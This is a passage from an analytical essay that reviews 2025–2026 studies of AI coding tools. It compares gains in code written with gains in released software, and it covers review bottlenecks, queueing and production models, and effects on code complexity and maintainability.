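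Surveys can also ask what people would sacrifice to keep AI tools, instead of asking about time. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, and some offered more than their entire estimated salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of the work. METR suggests giving respondents a real chance of losing access for a month, so that they have a reason to think carefully about their answers.

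## From written code to released software

Surveys and AI judges both rely on guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. Two large studies from 2026 instead use records of the work itself, from the first lines of code to a release or a finished task. Demirer and colleagues studied individual developers on GitHub, while Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied whole companies. Both found that developers wrote much more code after they or their employers adopted agents, but that the amount of finished software rose far less.

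### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot use. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool from the first sign of its use. For autocomplete, this was the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. For Claude Code, it was the developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. For Codex and Copilot's autonomous agent, it was the first pull request that the agent opened on the developer's behalf. They then compared each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier.

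People who adopt an autonomous agent usually also start using interactive agents more. To separate the two effects, Demirer and colleagues attributed commits in an agent's own pull requests to autonomous agents, and any change in these people's other commits to interactive agents. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tools | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
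|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | No estimate |
| Sum | +1,628% | +290% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The bottom row contains the study's best-known figures. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% once autonomous agents are added too. With all three, projects rise by about 50% and releases by about 30%, so the percentage gain in releases is only about a sixth of the gain in commits. The widely quoted figures of 741% for lines of code, 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases are for interactive agents alone.

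The 180% figure adds together estimates for different people in different years. It also treats each gain as a percentage of the same starting level, although many of those who adopted agents in 2025 probably had autocomplete already. If the gains are multiplied instead, commits rise by about 230% and releases by about a third, so the estimate for releases hardly changes.

Autonomous agents have no release figure because they can't publish releases themselves. Their users are also in the sample for interactive agents, so the 20% figure should include any extra releases these people made.

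"Projects worked on" is the number of separate projects a developer changed in a week, so an increase doesn't mean the developer finished more of them. Releases are closer to finished work, but a small repair and a major new version each count as one. If a team released once a month and agents helped it put twice as many features into each release, the release count would stay the same.

The estimates for releases also cover fewer people. Demirer and colleagues calculated each change as a percentage of the developer's earlier average, so they had to leave out anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who published their first program with an agent's help. For interactive agents, this left about 14,000 adopters, compared with about 121,000 for commits. They found the same shrinking gains among developers with different levels of activity, so the change of sample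 is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Less active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged less than one a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting each group's gain by its earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, which probably matters more to an employer than the 109% rise for the average developer.

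Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers, and the study can't separate these explanations. Microsoft supplied some of the data, but the results don't obviously favour the company, because its interactive agent had the smallest effect on commits of the three tools.

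Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits stabilised over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November. The 2022 autocomplete adopters, whose model stayed the same, had no late rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice with the tool, drove the later gains from agents. A 30-week average may therefore understate the gain from the newest model at the end of that period.

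The study's figures may also have changed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article from October, reports that the study covers more than 500,000 developers and gives cumulative gains of 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases. A month earlier, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gave the original 180%, 50% and 30%. If the October figures come from a newer version of the study, its estimates for commits and projects have risen but its estimate for releases has not.

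### Busy developers, padded code and slow releases

Demirer and colleagues tested how far busy periods could bias their results by running the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with what it needs to run. Commits jumped by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker in the first week after adoption, then settled at about 14% and 23% above the comparison group. The researchers see no lasting effect for GitHub Pro. They treat Docker's 23% as an upper limit on the bias, since Docker may itself save time.

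The 109% gain for interactive agents is far above that limit. The 36% gain for autocomplete is much closer, so busy adopters could account for a good part of it. If the release figures have the same bias, the true gain in releases is even smaller.

Demirer and colleagues also say that their autocomplete results agree with the company experiments by Cui and colleagues, but the agreement is looser when the same measures are compared. Cui and colleagues estimated gains of 26% in pull requests and 14% in commits, while Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study estimated 11% in pull requests and 36% in commits. The experimental estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with the GitHub figures, but they don't strongly confirm them.

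The length of AI-written code also complicates the comparison. After developers adopted interactive agents, lines of code rose 741% and commits rose 109%, so a typical commit may have become roughly four times as long. Some of the difference between those two figures may therefore be padding rather than extra work. Even if lines are ignored, commits rose far more than releases, which increased by 20%.

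Agents could also inflate that difference by leading people to split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues reply that the average commit did not get shorter. This is only partly reassuring, because if the same work now takes more lines of code, each commit could contain less useful work without being shorter. The comparison between pull requests and releases has the same weakness.

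Releases may also take time. Code that a developer writes in week 25 may reach users in week 40, after the study has stopped following her. Commits jumped at adoption, but the gain in releases built up gradually and may not have reached its final level by week 30.

The study also covers only public code, and many commercial products are developed entirely in private. In November 2025, its method could identify 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent, although it captured 73% of those people's use of the agent.

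### More new apps, but no more use

If agents help people finish more software, more of it should be reaching the public. Demirer and colleagues first looked at totals for all of GitHub. The numbers of merged pull requests and new public projects grew steadily from 2019 to 2024 and sped up in early 2025, with pull requests accelerating more. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of public commits.

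The researchers then counted the new apps appearing each month in four marketplaces:

| Marketplace | Before agents spread | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | About 30,000–50,000 a month | About 100,000 in April |
| Google Play Store | Fell from over 120,000 in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025 | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
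| SourceForge (mainly desktop software) | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The timing broadly fits the spread of agents, but it can't show that agents caused the increase. Chrome extensions had already begun to increase in 2024, perhaps because autocomplete and chatbots were enough to build such small programs. Developers may also have built some of the new apps because customers wanted AI features, whether or not they used AI to write them.

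Demirer and colleagues measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They had these data for every marketplace except SourceForge. Total use was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 on the Apple and Google stores, and it fell for Chrome extensions, continuing an earlier decline. Because there were more new apps, each received less use on average.

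During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers gained little from the extra apps, even in choices better suited to their tastes.

That conclusion is too strong, because the share of ignored apps can grow while users find just as many good apps as before. If a store goes from 40,000 new apps a month to 60,000, while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings stays at 8,400. Some of the good apps users find may also be better than the ones they would otherwise have used.

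The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. When developers publish more apps, those apps compete for the same top places in search results and the same free time. If agents mainly help companies improve existing apps, neither the number of new apps nor their downloads will show it. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own staff.

### Completed work at 718 firms

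Chen and Stratton can see much of this private work because their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million events involving 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and progress on tasks in Jira, an issue tracker. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

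The researchers compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Before buying one, a firm usually needs legal and security approval and often runs a trial. They argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast the firm would have grown without the tools. This is plausible, but a firm that takes a year to approve a coding tool may also be slow to release software.

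AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

The researchers measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and completed "epics", which are projects or features made up of many issues. An issue counts as resolved once the team has deployed the work to production. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant.

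Agents may still have increased finished work. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%, but smaller gains are compatible with the data. At a firm with 200 engineers, a 12% gain would be like hiring 24 more, and it would mean that about half of the 23% gain in pull requests had carried over to finished work. The August results are good evidence that finished work rose less than code, but much weaker evidence that it did not rise at all.

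The count could miss a gain if firms started writing larger issues. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. The check might miss improvements not requested in the issue, such as extra tests. Jellyfish, in a post about a preliminary version of the study, suggests that engineers may spend some of their saved time on testing, careful reviews and old problems in the code. It adds that cautious firms may use AI on minor bugs before they try it on important features.

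A firm could also benefit by producing the same amount with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, based on LinkedIn profiles, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, based on activity in Jellyfish. The study therefore cannot exclude a 10% cut in engineers, which would raise output per engineer by 11% if the firm finished as much work as before.

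### Slower reviews and more revisions

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to a bottleneck in code review. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version of their paper found that the average review took 49% longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests on which they requested changes rose from 13% to 25%. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so it doesn't explain the extra work.

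Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month. Reviewers requested changes on 13 and accepted the other 87 as they were. After the firm adopts agents, it opens 123 a month, and reviewers request changes on about 31. This leaves about 92 that need no changes, only 6% more than before. The other 18 or so extra pull requests may still reach customers, but only after someone revises them and a reviewer reads them again.

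Reviewers may request more changes because agents produce worse code, or because firms have tightened their rules. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that her firm began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on her project, and he looked at her work about once a week. In a case like this, the policy causes much of the delay, even if code quality was the original reason for it.

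Firms had tried to add review capacity, and the share of workers who did reviews rose by 14%. Nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 11% of pull requests and wrote 23% of review comments. The study is therefore a poor test of how well AI review would work if firms used it on every change.

Chen and Stratton revised the study in November with data up to August 2026. The blogger Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results, which are noticeably more favourable to agents:

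| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 718 | 655 |
| End of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

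The new estimate for resolved issues is above the earlier limit of 12%. The two versions cover different firms and periods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Agents improved during 2026, and some projects that firms had started earlier would have reached customers by August. Either of these, or the change in the sample, could explain the larger gain. The most reasonable reading of the November results is that agents probably raised finished work somewhat, and that a little over a third of the gain in pull requests carried through to finished work.

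The revision also reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and that the review itself took 58.5% longer. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. This makes it hard to clear the queue by hiring, because new engineers must learn the system before they can judge changes to it. Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms moved labour from coding, which fell by 22.7%, to review, which rose by 43.4%.

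Neither study can show whether the finished software was better or worse. Demirer and colleagues can measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, but Woodruff points out that they have no data on production incidents.

### Why the two studies differ in size

Interactive agents raised commits by 109% in the GitHub study, while agents raised them by 20% in the August version of Chen and Stratton's. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as adoption. Demirer and colleagues follow people who used the tool. Chen and Stratton follow firms that bought it, where many engineers may have used it rarely or never. If users and non-users start with similar output and don't affect each other, then

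change across the firm = share of engineers using agents × average change among users

If a fifth of a firm's engineers used agents and each doubled her commits, the firm's total would rise by 20%. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why their estimates are lower than those in other studies. They don't measure individual gains, so the GitHub results can't show what a firm should expect from buying licences for everyone.

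Developers in the GitHub study also did different work from engineers at Jellyfish's customers. Before adopting agents, the median developers in the study made only about two or three public commits a week, and for many this was probably a side project or a small part of their job. A developer can double her output on a hobby project without a specification meeting or a colleague's approval, whereas an engineer at a Jellyfish customer usually needs both and already writes code for much of the week. The GitHub study also gives an occasional contributor's percentage gain as much weight as a full-time developer's, which raises its average.

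The Microsoft study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues helps separate these explanations because it follows individual adopters doing company work. Its estimated gain of 24% in pull requests is much closer to Chen and Stratton's 23% than to the 65% for interactive agents on GitHub. This suggests that the setting matters as well as the number of people using the tool. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Microsoft engineers already had an agent in their editors.

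The two studies agree more closely about finished work. On GitHub, releases rose by 20% with interactive agents, and in the November version of the firm study, resolved issues rose by 13.7%. One release may combine dozens of resolved issues, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, the studies used very different methods and samples, and both suggest that the gain in finished work up to mid-2026 was well below the gain in code.

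### What vendors' data add

Companies that sell engineering tools have published larger datasets, but these are weaker evidence because most lack a credible comparison group. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analysed records of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests than teams that used it little, but their reviews took 91% longer. The pattern resembles Chen and Stratton's, but the heavy users may already have been more productive.

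The 21% and 98% figures come from Faros's customer logs, though people often credit them to DORA, whose 2025 report relies on a questionnaire. The confusion may have arisen because Faros also looked at DORA's delivery measures and found no improvement in them.

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, reported in its *State of Software Delivery* (2026) that average activity on its platform rose by 59% in a year. For the median team, activity rose by about 15% on the branches where developers prepare changes, but fell by about 7% on the main branch, from which teams usually release. DX found that pull requests per developer rose by only about 10% across some 400 companies between late 2024 and early 2026, while AI use rose by about 65%. A team's activity can change for many reasons, and both vendors sell products that they say help companies get more from AI.

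GitHub's own figures show that the activity data are quickly going out of date. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits to GitHub). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. The number of agent-drafted pull requests grew about sixfold, which implies that the total grew about two and a half times in six months. Demirer and colleagues' developer records end in March and the data in Chen and Stratton's revision end in August, so neither study shows how much of this latest surge became finished software.

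## Why large coding gains can yield small delivery gains

AI tools can greatly speed up coding and still have little effect on releases, because people still do the rest of the work at their old pace. How much of the gain is lost depends on what share of the work is coding, how far extra code can make up for scarce human effort, and how close reviewers already are to their limit.

### The work outside coding

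Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for working out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It applies to any job made of several parts. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ k]

Suppose the furniture company's invoice feature takes ten days of work, with three spent on coding and seven on discussion, review, testing and deployment. If an AI tool triples the coding speed, coding takes one day and the whole feature takes eight, so the company finishes it 1.25 times as fast. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the other seven days would remain, and the company would finish the feature 1.43 times as fast.

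The 30% share is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, the estimate in Atlassian's report, even instant coding would make them 1.19 times as fast. Much of the remaining work happens after the code is written. At Google, a developer actively works on a typical change for about an hour between sending it for review and submitting it, according to research cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of evidence on coding agents.

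Amdahl's law also assumes that the other work takes no longer than before. The essay *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out that that work may take longer if a team doesn't adapt its workflow to AI output. If the invoice code needs an extra day of review, the feature takes nine days and the speedup falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

### How a gain passes from one stage to the next

Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. To produce a pull request, for example, a developer needs commits, but she also has to fit them together and check them. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

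[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol θ is the percentage by which a stage's output would rise, before AI, if the output of the stage below rose by 1%. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from the stage below can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, the stage needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so extra code is of little use without extra effort. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce effort. The symbol ρ is σ converted to the form used in the formula. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes A^θ.

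Take a 2.8-fold gain, which is Demirer and colleagues' estimate for commits with all three generations of tools, and set θ to 0.5 for illustration. If σ is 0.25, then ρ is −3 and the next stage gains

[0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

The table shows how this changes with σ.

| σ | Gain at the next stage from a 2.8-fold gain | Gain at the next stage from an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24-fold | 1.26-fold |
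| 0.50 | 1.47-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.60-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 | 1.67-fold | No limit |

If σ is 0.25, a 2.8-fold increase in commits already yields nearly all the delivery gain that unlimited commits could. The value of σ matters even more for forecasts than for present gains, because the maximum delivery gain rises from 1.26-fold when σ is 0.25 to 8-fold when it is 0.75.

The gain shrinks at each later layer, so a tool that helps close to release can raise releases more than a much more powerful tool that only writes code. Autocomplete enters at the first of the six layers, and its gain passes through five more. An autonomous agent can produce whole pull requests, so its gain passes through only two more, projects and releases. With θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, a 50% increase in pull requests would raise releases by about 18%, while a 50% increase in lines of code would raise them by about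 6%. Even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

The model also covers cases where AI does a stage's work and a person checks it. If a reviewer can check five AI-written changes an hour, the stage produces at most five an hour, however many the AI writes. A better AI could raise that limit by writing changes that are easier to check.

### Where the 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues inferred θ and σ by starting from autocomplete's effect on lines of code and finding the values that best reproduced its smaller effects on files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, assuming that both are the same at every layer. They then applied these values to agents, as if agents also only wrote lines of code. The predictions below use the rounded values.

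| Measure | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, estimated from data | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, estimated from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The model fits the autocomplete results well, except for pull requests, but this is weak support for it because the researchers chose two values to match five numbers. They also say that the model is highly stylised and that they have not identified the real production function.

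The results for agents are a better test of the model, and its predictions for them are far too low. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help directly at later stages, which is plausible because agents can edit several files and open pull requests. But the difference could also be explained by a higher σ, or by developers putting more hours into their projects after adopting an agent. If any shortfall in the predictions can count as help at a later stage, the model is hard to prove wrong with these data.

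A low σ might also reflect something other than scarce human effort, such as a fixed monthly release date. Demirer and colleagues found some shrinkage from layer to layer with GitHub Pro and Docker, which contain no AI, although their effects were much smaller throughout. In the model, final output means the quality of the released software, while the data only count releases.

### Review as a queue

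The production model leaves out waiting. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary as they do in the simplest queueing model, then

average days from submission to approval = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

When eight changes arrive for review each day, a change takes half a day on average to get through. If an AI tool raises arrivals by 20%, to 9.6 a day, the average rises to two and a half days. The reviewers work as fast as before, but they have very little spare time to catch up after a busy morning.

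The team still approves 9.6 changes a day in the long run, so its output has risen by the full 20%. Long waits alone therefore don't show that review is holding back output. But if arrivals rise to 12 a day, the team can approve only 10, and the backlog grows by two changes a day.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula:

average wait before review starts = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

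Here u is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of the time per change divided by its average. Their model counts later repairs in the time per change, because errors that escape review come back to the same people. AI can therefore reduce the average time per change but lengthen the wait, if most changes take less time and a few need long repairs. Suppose eight changes arrive each day and take a tenth of a day on average, with c equal to 1, as in the simplest queue. The average wait is then 0.4 days. If AI cuts the average time by 10% but raises c² from 1 to 4, the wait rises to 0.58 days.

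For a team that already has more work than it can handle, Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI helps only if

review time + chance of an escaped error × repair time < time to do the work by hand

If a task takes two hours by hand, reviewing an AI-written change takes half an hour and repairing one takes six hours, then AI reduces the average labour per task to 1.1 hours when one change in ten needs repair, but raises it to 2.3 hours when three in ten do. Even when AI saves labour per task, the team has to use it for enough tasks to bring its total workload below capacity. Overloaded reviewers also have good reason to check less, since every extra minute on one change delays all the others.

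### Lower quality and more review

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes both engineers' productivity and the quality of the code they send for review. If quality falls, each change needs more review, so review can become a bottleneck even when the number of changes rises only modestly.

In Chen and Stratton's August data, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to 25% after firms adopted agents. In the queue example, suppose each such request leads to one more reading of the same length, and the team can do ten readings a day. Before agents, the team could clear up to 8.8 pull requests a day (10 ÷ 1.13), enough for the eight that arrived. With agents, engineers open 20% more, or 9.6 a day, but the team can clear only eight (10 ÷ 1.25), so it finishes no more work than before.

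In this example, more review capacity would help more than better drafts. Two more readings a day would clear all 9.6 changes, while the team would clear 8.8 if the share needing revision returned to 13%. Pipeline Mag argues, however, that hiring reviewers or adding an AI reviewer may target the wrong cause, because the drafts are the problem. Which remedy is cheaper depends on how hard it is to find people who know the code well enough to review it.

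### Moving people and automating review

Demirer and colleagues call their assumption of fixed human effort "a significant simplification", and it makes a big difference. Suppose people produce the output of both stages and can move their hours freely between them. If they had divided their time in the best way before AI arrived, the gain would be

[θA^(σ−1) + (1 − θ)]^(1/(σ−1))

If people use the time they save on the rest of the work, then with θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, a 2.8-fold gain upstream produces a gain of about 1.5-fold at the next stage instead of 1.24-fold. The maximum gain at that stage rises from 1.26-fold to about 2.5-fold. As σ approaches zero, this formula becomes Amdahl's law, which makes the same assumption about saved time.

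Real teams are somewhere between fixed effort and free movement. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it in April 2026. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

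The company coped mainly by changing what review involved. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were so many more pull requests, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, and the number of reviewers grew by a similar factor. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The fixed-effort assumption therefore fits careful review at this company fairly well, but merging no longer depended on careful review. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts this fall in checking when reviewers are busy, although the company's decision to automate review would have had a similar effect.

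The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. The study lacked issue-tracker data, so it can't show how much finished work the extra pull requests produced.

AI review may not shorten the pull request queue at every company. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a November study based on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it reported as much difficulty keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. The tools may still help, because developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to use them. Developers gave the highest ratings to measures taken before a human reviewer opens the pull request. Some apparently no longer read their own code before submitting it.

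Managing a whole queue is also harder for AI than checking one change, because pull requests can conflict with or depend on each other. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on queues of such pull requests from 18 projects. The models handled a queue exactly right in only 8 of 324 attempts. This is a strict standard, and a team could still save time with a model that got most of the queue right.

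Bhati points out that requiring people to read every line of code limits output to what they can read, but that if one model approves another's code, there may be little independent evidence that it works. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk, with far less scrutiny for a change to the documentation than for a change to the payment system. More automated tests don't necessarily help. In one experiment Bhati describes, telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to how many tasks they solved.

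A company could also check AI's work less often. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and AI repeats any work that fails. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step takes about 33 minutes on average, while checking only the end takes about 14. If AI gets each step right only 50% of the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the end takes 80, because all three steps have to succeed in the same attempt. A modest improvement in AI could therefore make it worthwhile to reorganise the job, and values of θ and σ fitted to autocomplete in 2022 would no longer apply.

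### Evidence that could refute the models

Amdahl's law is the easiest explanation to test, because a company can record how its staff spend their time. If coding takes up 30% of the work, the law implies that a tool that speeds up only coding can increase delivered output at most 1.43-fold with the same staff, hours and quality. If output doubled under those conditions, the law would be wrong for that company.

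To test the production model, researchers need to change human effort directly rather than infer its importance from the shrinking gains. They could randomly give some teams 10% more hours for a later stage, such as review. If θ is 0.5 and the elasticity σ is 0.25, the extra hours should raise that stage's output by about 4.5% in teams without AI and by about 9.5% in teams where AI has already multiplied the preceding stage's output by 2.8. If σ is 1, the gain should be about 5% in both. Similar gains in both kinds of team would count strongly against the low value of σ.

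If queueing for review explains the delays, they should grow most where reviewers were already close to full capacity. If they grow just as much where reviewers have time to spare, a stricter approval rule or code that is harder to understand is a more likely cause. If a team clears its review queue but its customers get no more features, review was not the bottleneck. The limit could be a later stage, such as testing or a fixed release date, or the extra code may have had little value.

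## Code quality and reliability

A team that releases a feature sooner may later lose some of the time it saved if the code breaks in production or is hard to change. The two big studies of output provide little evidence on this, but other researchers have run analysis tools over the code, asked a second developer to change it, or traced bugs back to the change that caused them, and vendors of engineering software have counted incidents.

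### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Most of the 806 GitHub projects that He and colleagues followed adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. To find comparable projects, the researchers built a model that predicts adoption from a project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They matched each adopter with three projects in the same programming language that seemed about as likely to adopt Cursor but never did. Without this matching, they might have compared fast-growing projects, which may be more likely to try new tools, with projects that were not growing.

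Each month, the study counted commits and added lines, and ran SonarQube, a program that examines code without executing it. SonarQube warns of possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems, and scores complexity, meaning how hard the code is for a person to follow.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 |
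| Warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The changes in commits and duplicated lines could easily be due to chance. The average for lines added doesn't show that the increase was brief. In the first month after adoption, projects added several times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly above normal. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months the researchers tracked.

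The gain in commits looks brief and the increase in warnings and complexity looks lasting partly because of how they are measured. Commits are counted afresh each month, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. If a burst of new code in April adds 300 warnings and the developers stop using Cursor in June, SonarQube will still count those warnings in September unless someone has fixed them. The lasting increase therefore doesn't show that Cursor kept making the code worse.

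A bigger codebase has more warnings even if the code quality is the same. When He and colleagues adjusted for the growth in code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher than in similar projects. This suggests that most of the extra warnings came from having more code, and that the code was somewhat harder to follow.

The study covers mostly small projects, with a median of three contributors, and many may have had little code review. Some of SonarQube's warnings are false alarms, and the study did not count actual bugs. But the increases also appeared in the more active projects, though they were smaller there. They were larger where Cursor users had written most of the code.

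A later study of coding agents by Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern, with about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity, as reported in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The speed gains were large only in projects where agents were the first AI tool, but quality fell in the other projects too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among projects where agents came first, complexity rose about twice as much in those without written instructions for the agents. The studies share several researchers and use similar methods, so they are not fully independent.

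### How much complexity slows later work

He and colleagues also estimated whether a more complex codebase slows a project down. Their model predicts the lines added next month from this month's complexity, allowing for Cursor use, the size of the codebase and earlier output. If complexity is r times its former level, then

lines added next month = r^(−0.718) × lines expected at the former level

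The paper's coefficients imply that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by about 39%, and that doubling warnings cuts them by about 33%. The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from those coefficients.

Complexity rose by an average of 41.6% after adoption, which by this formula would cut the lines added by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8, so a project with average complexity growth would still add more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have to reach about 4.3 times its former level to cancel the gain. He and colleagues agree that growing complexity probably doesn't explain why the gain disappeared after two months.

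They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less or stopped. The data offer some support, because projects were still faster than expected in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration files, a sign of continued use. This evidence is weak, since developers may also edit those files more when they are busy.

Busy periods could explain part of the initial burst too. Demirer and colleagues found a large jump in commits when developers adopted Docker, which contains no AI. Some developers may have set up Cursor as they began a big piece of work, then slowed down when they finished it. In that case, He and colleagues' study would overstate both how much Cursor sped up work at first and how much lasting complexity it added to the code.

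### When another developer takes over

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested the maintainability of code directly by giving it to other people to change. The study ran between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who habitually used AI assistants and liked them worked with AI, and the others worked without it. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received a randomly chosen finished solution and had to extend it without AI.

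Everyone in a phase had the same task, so the AI group could not look better by doing easier work, which is a big advantage over most studies of public code. The researchers measured how long the second developer took, how much of the code the final tests covered, and CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes the CodeHealth tool, but the researchers registered their plan in advance.

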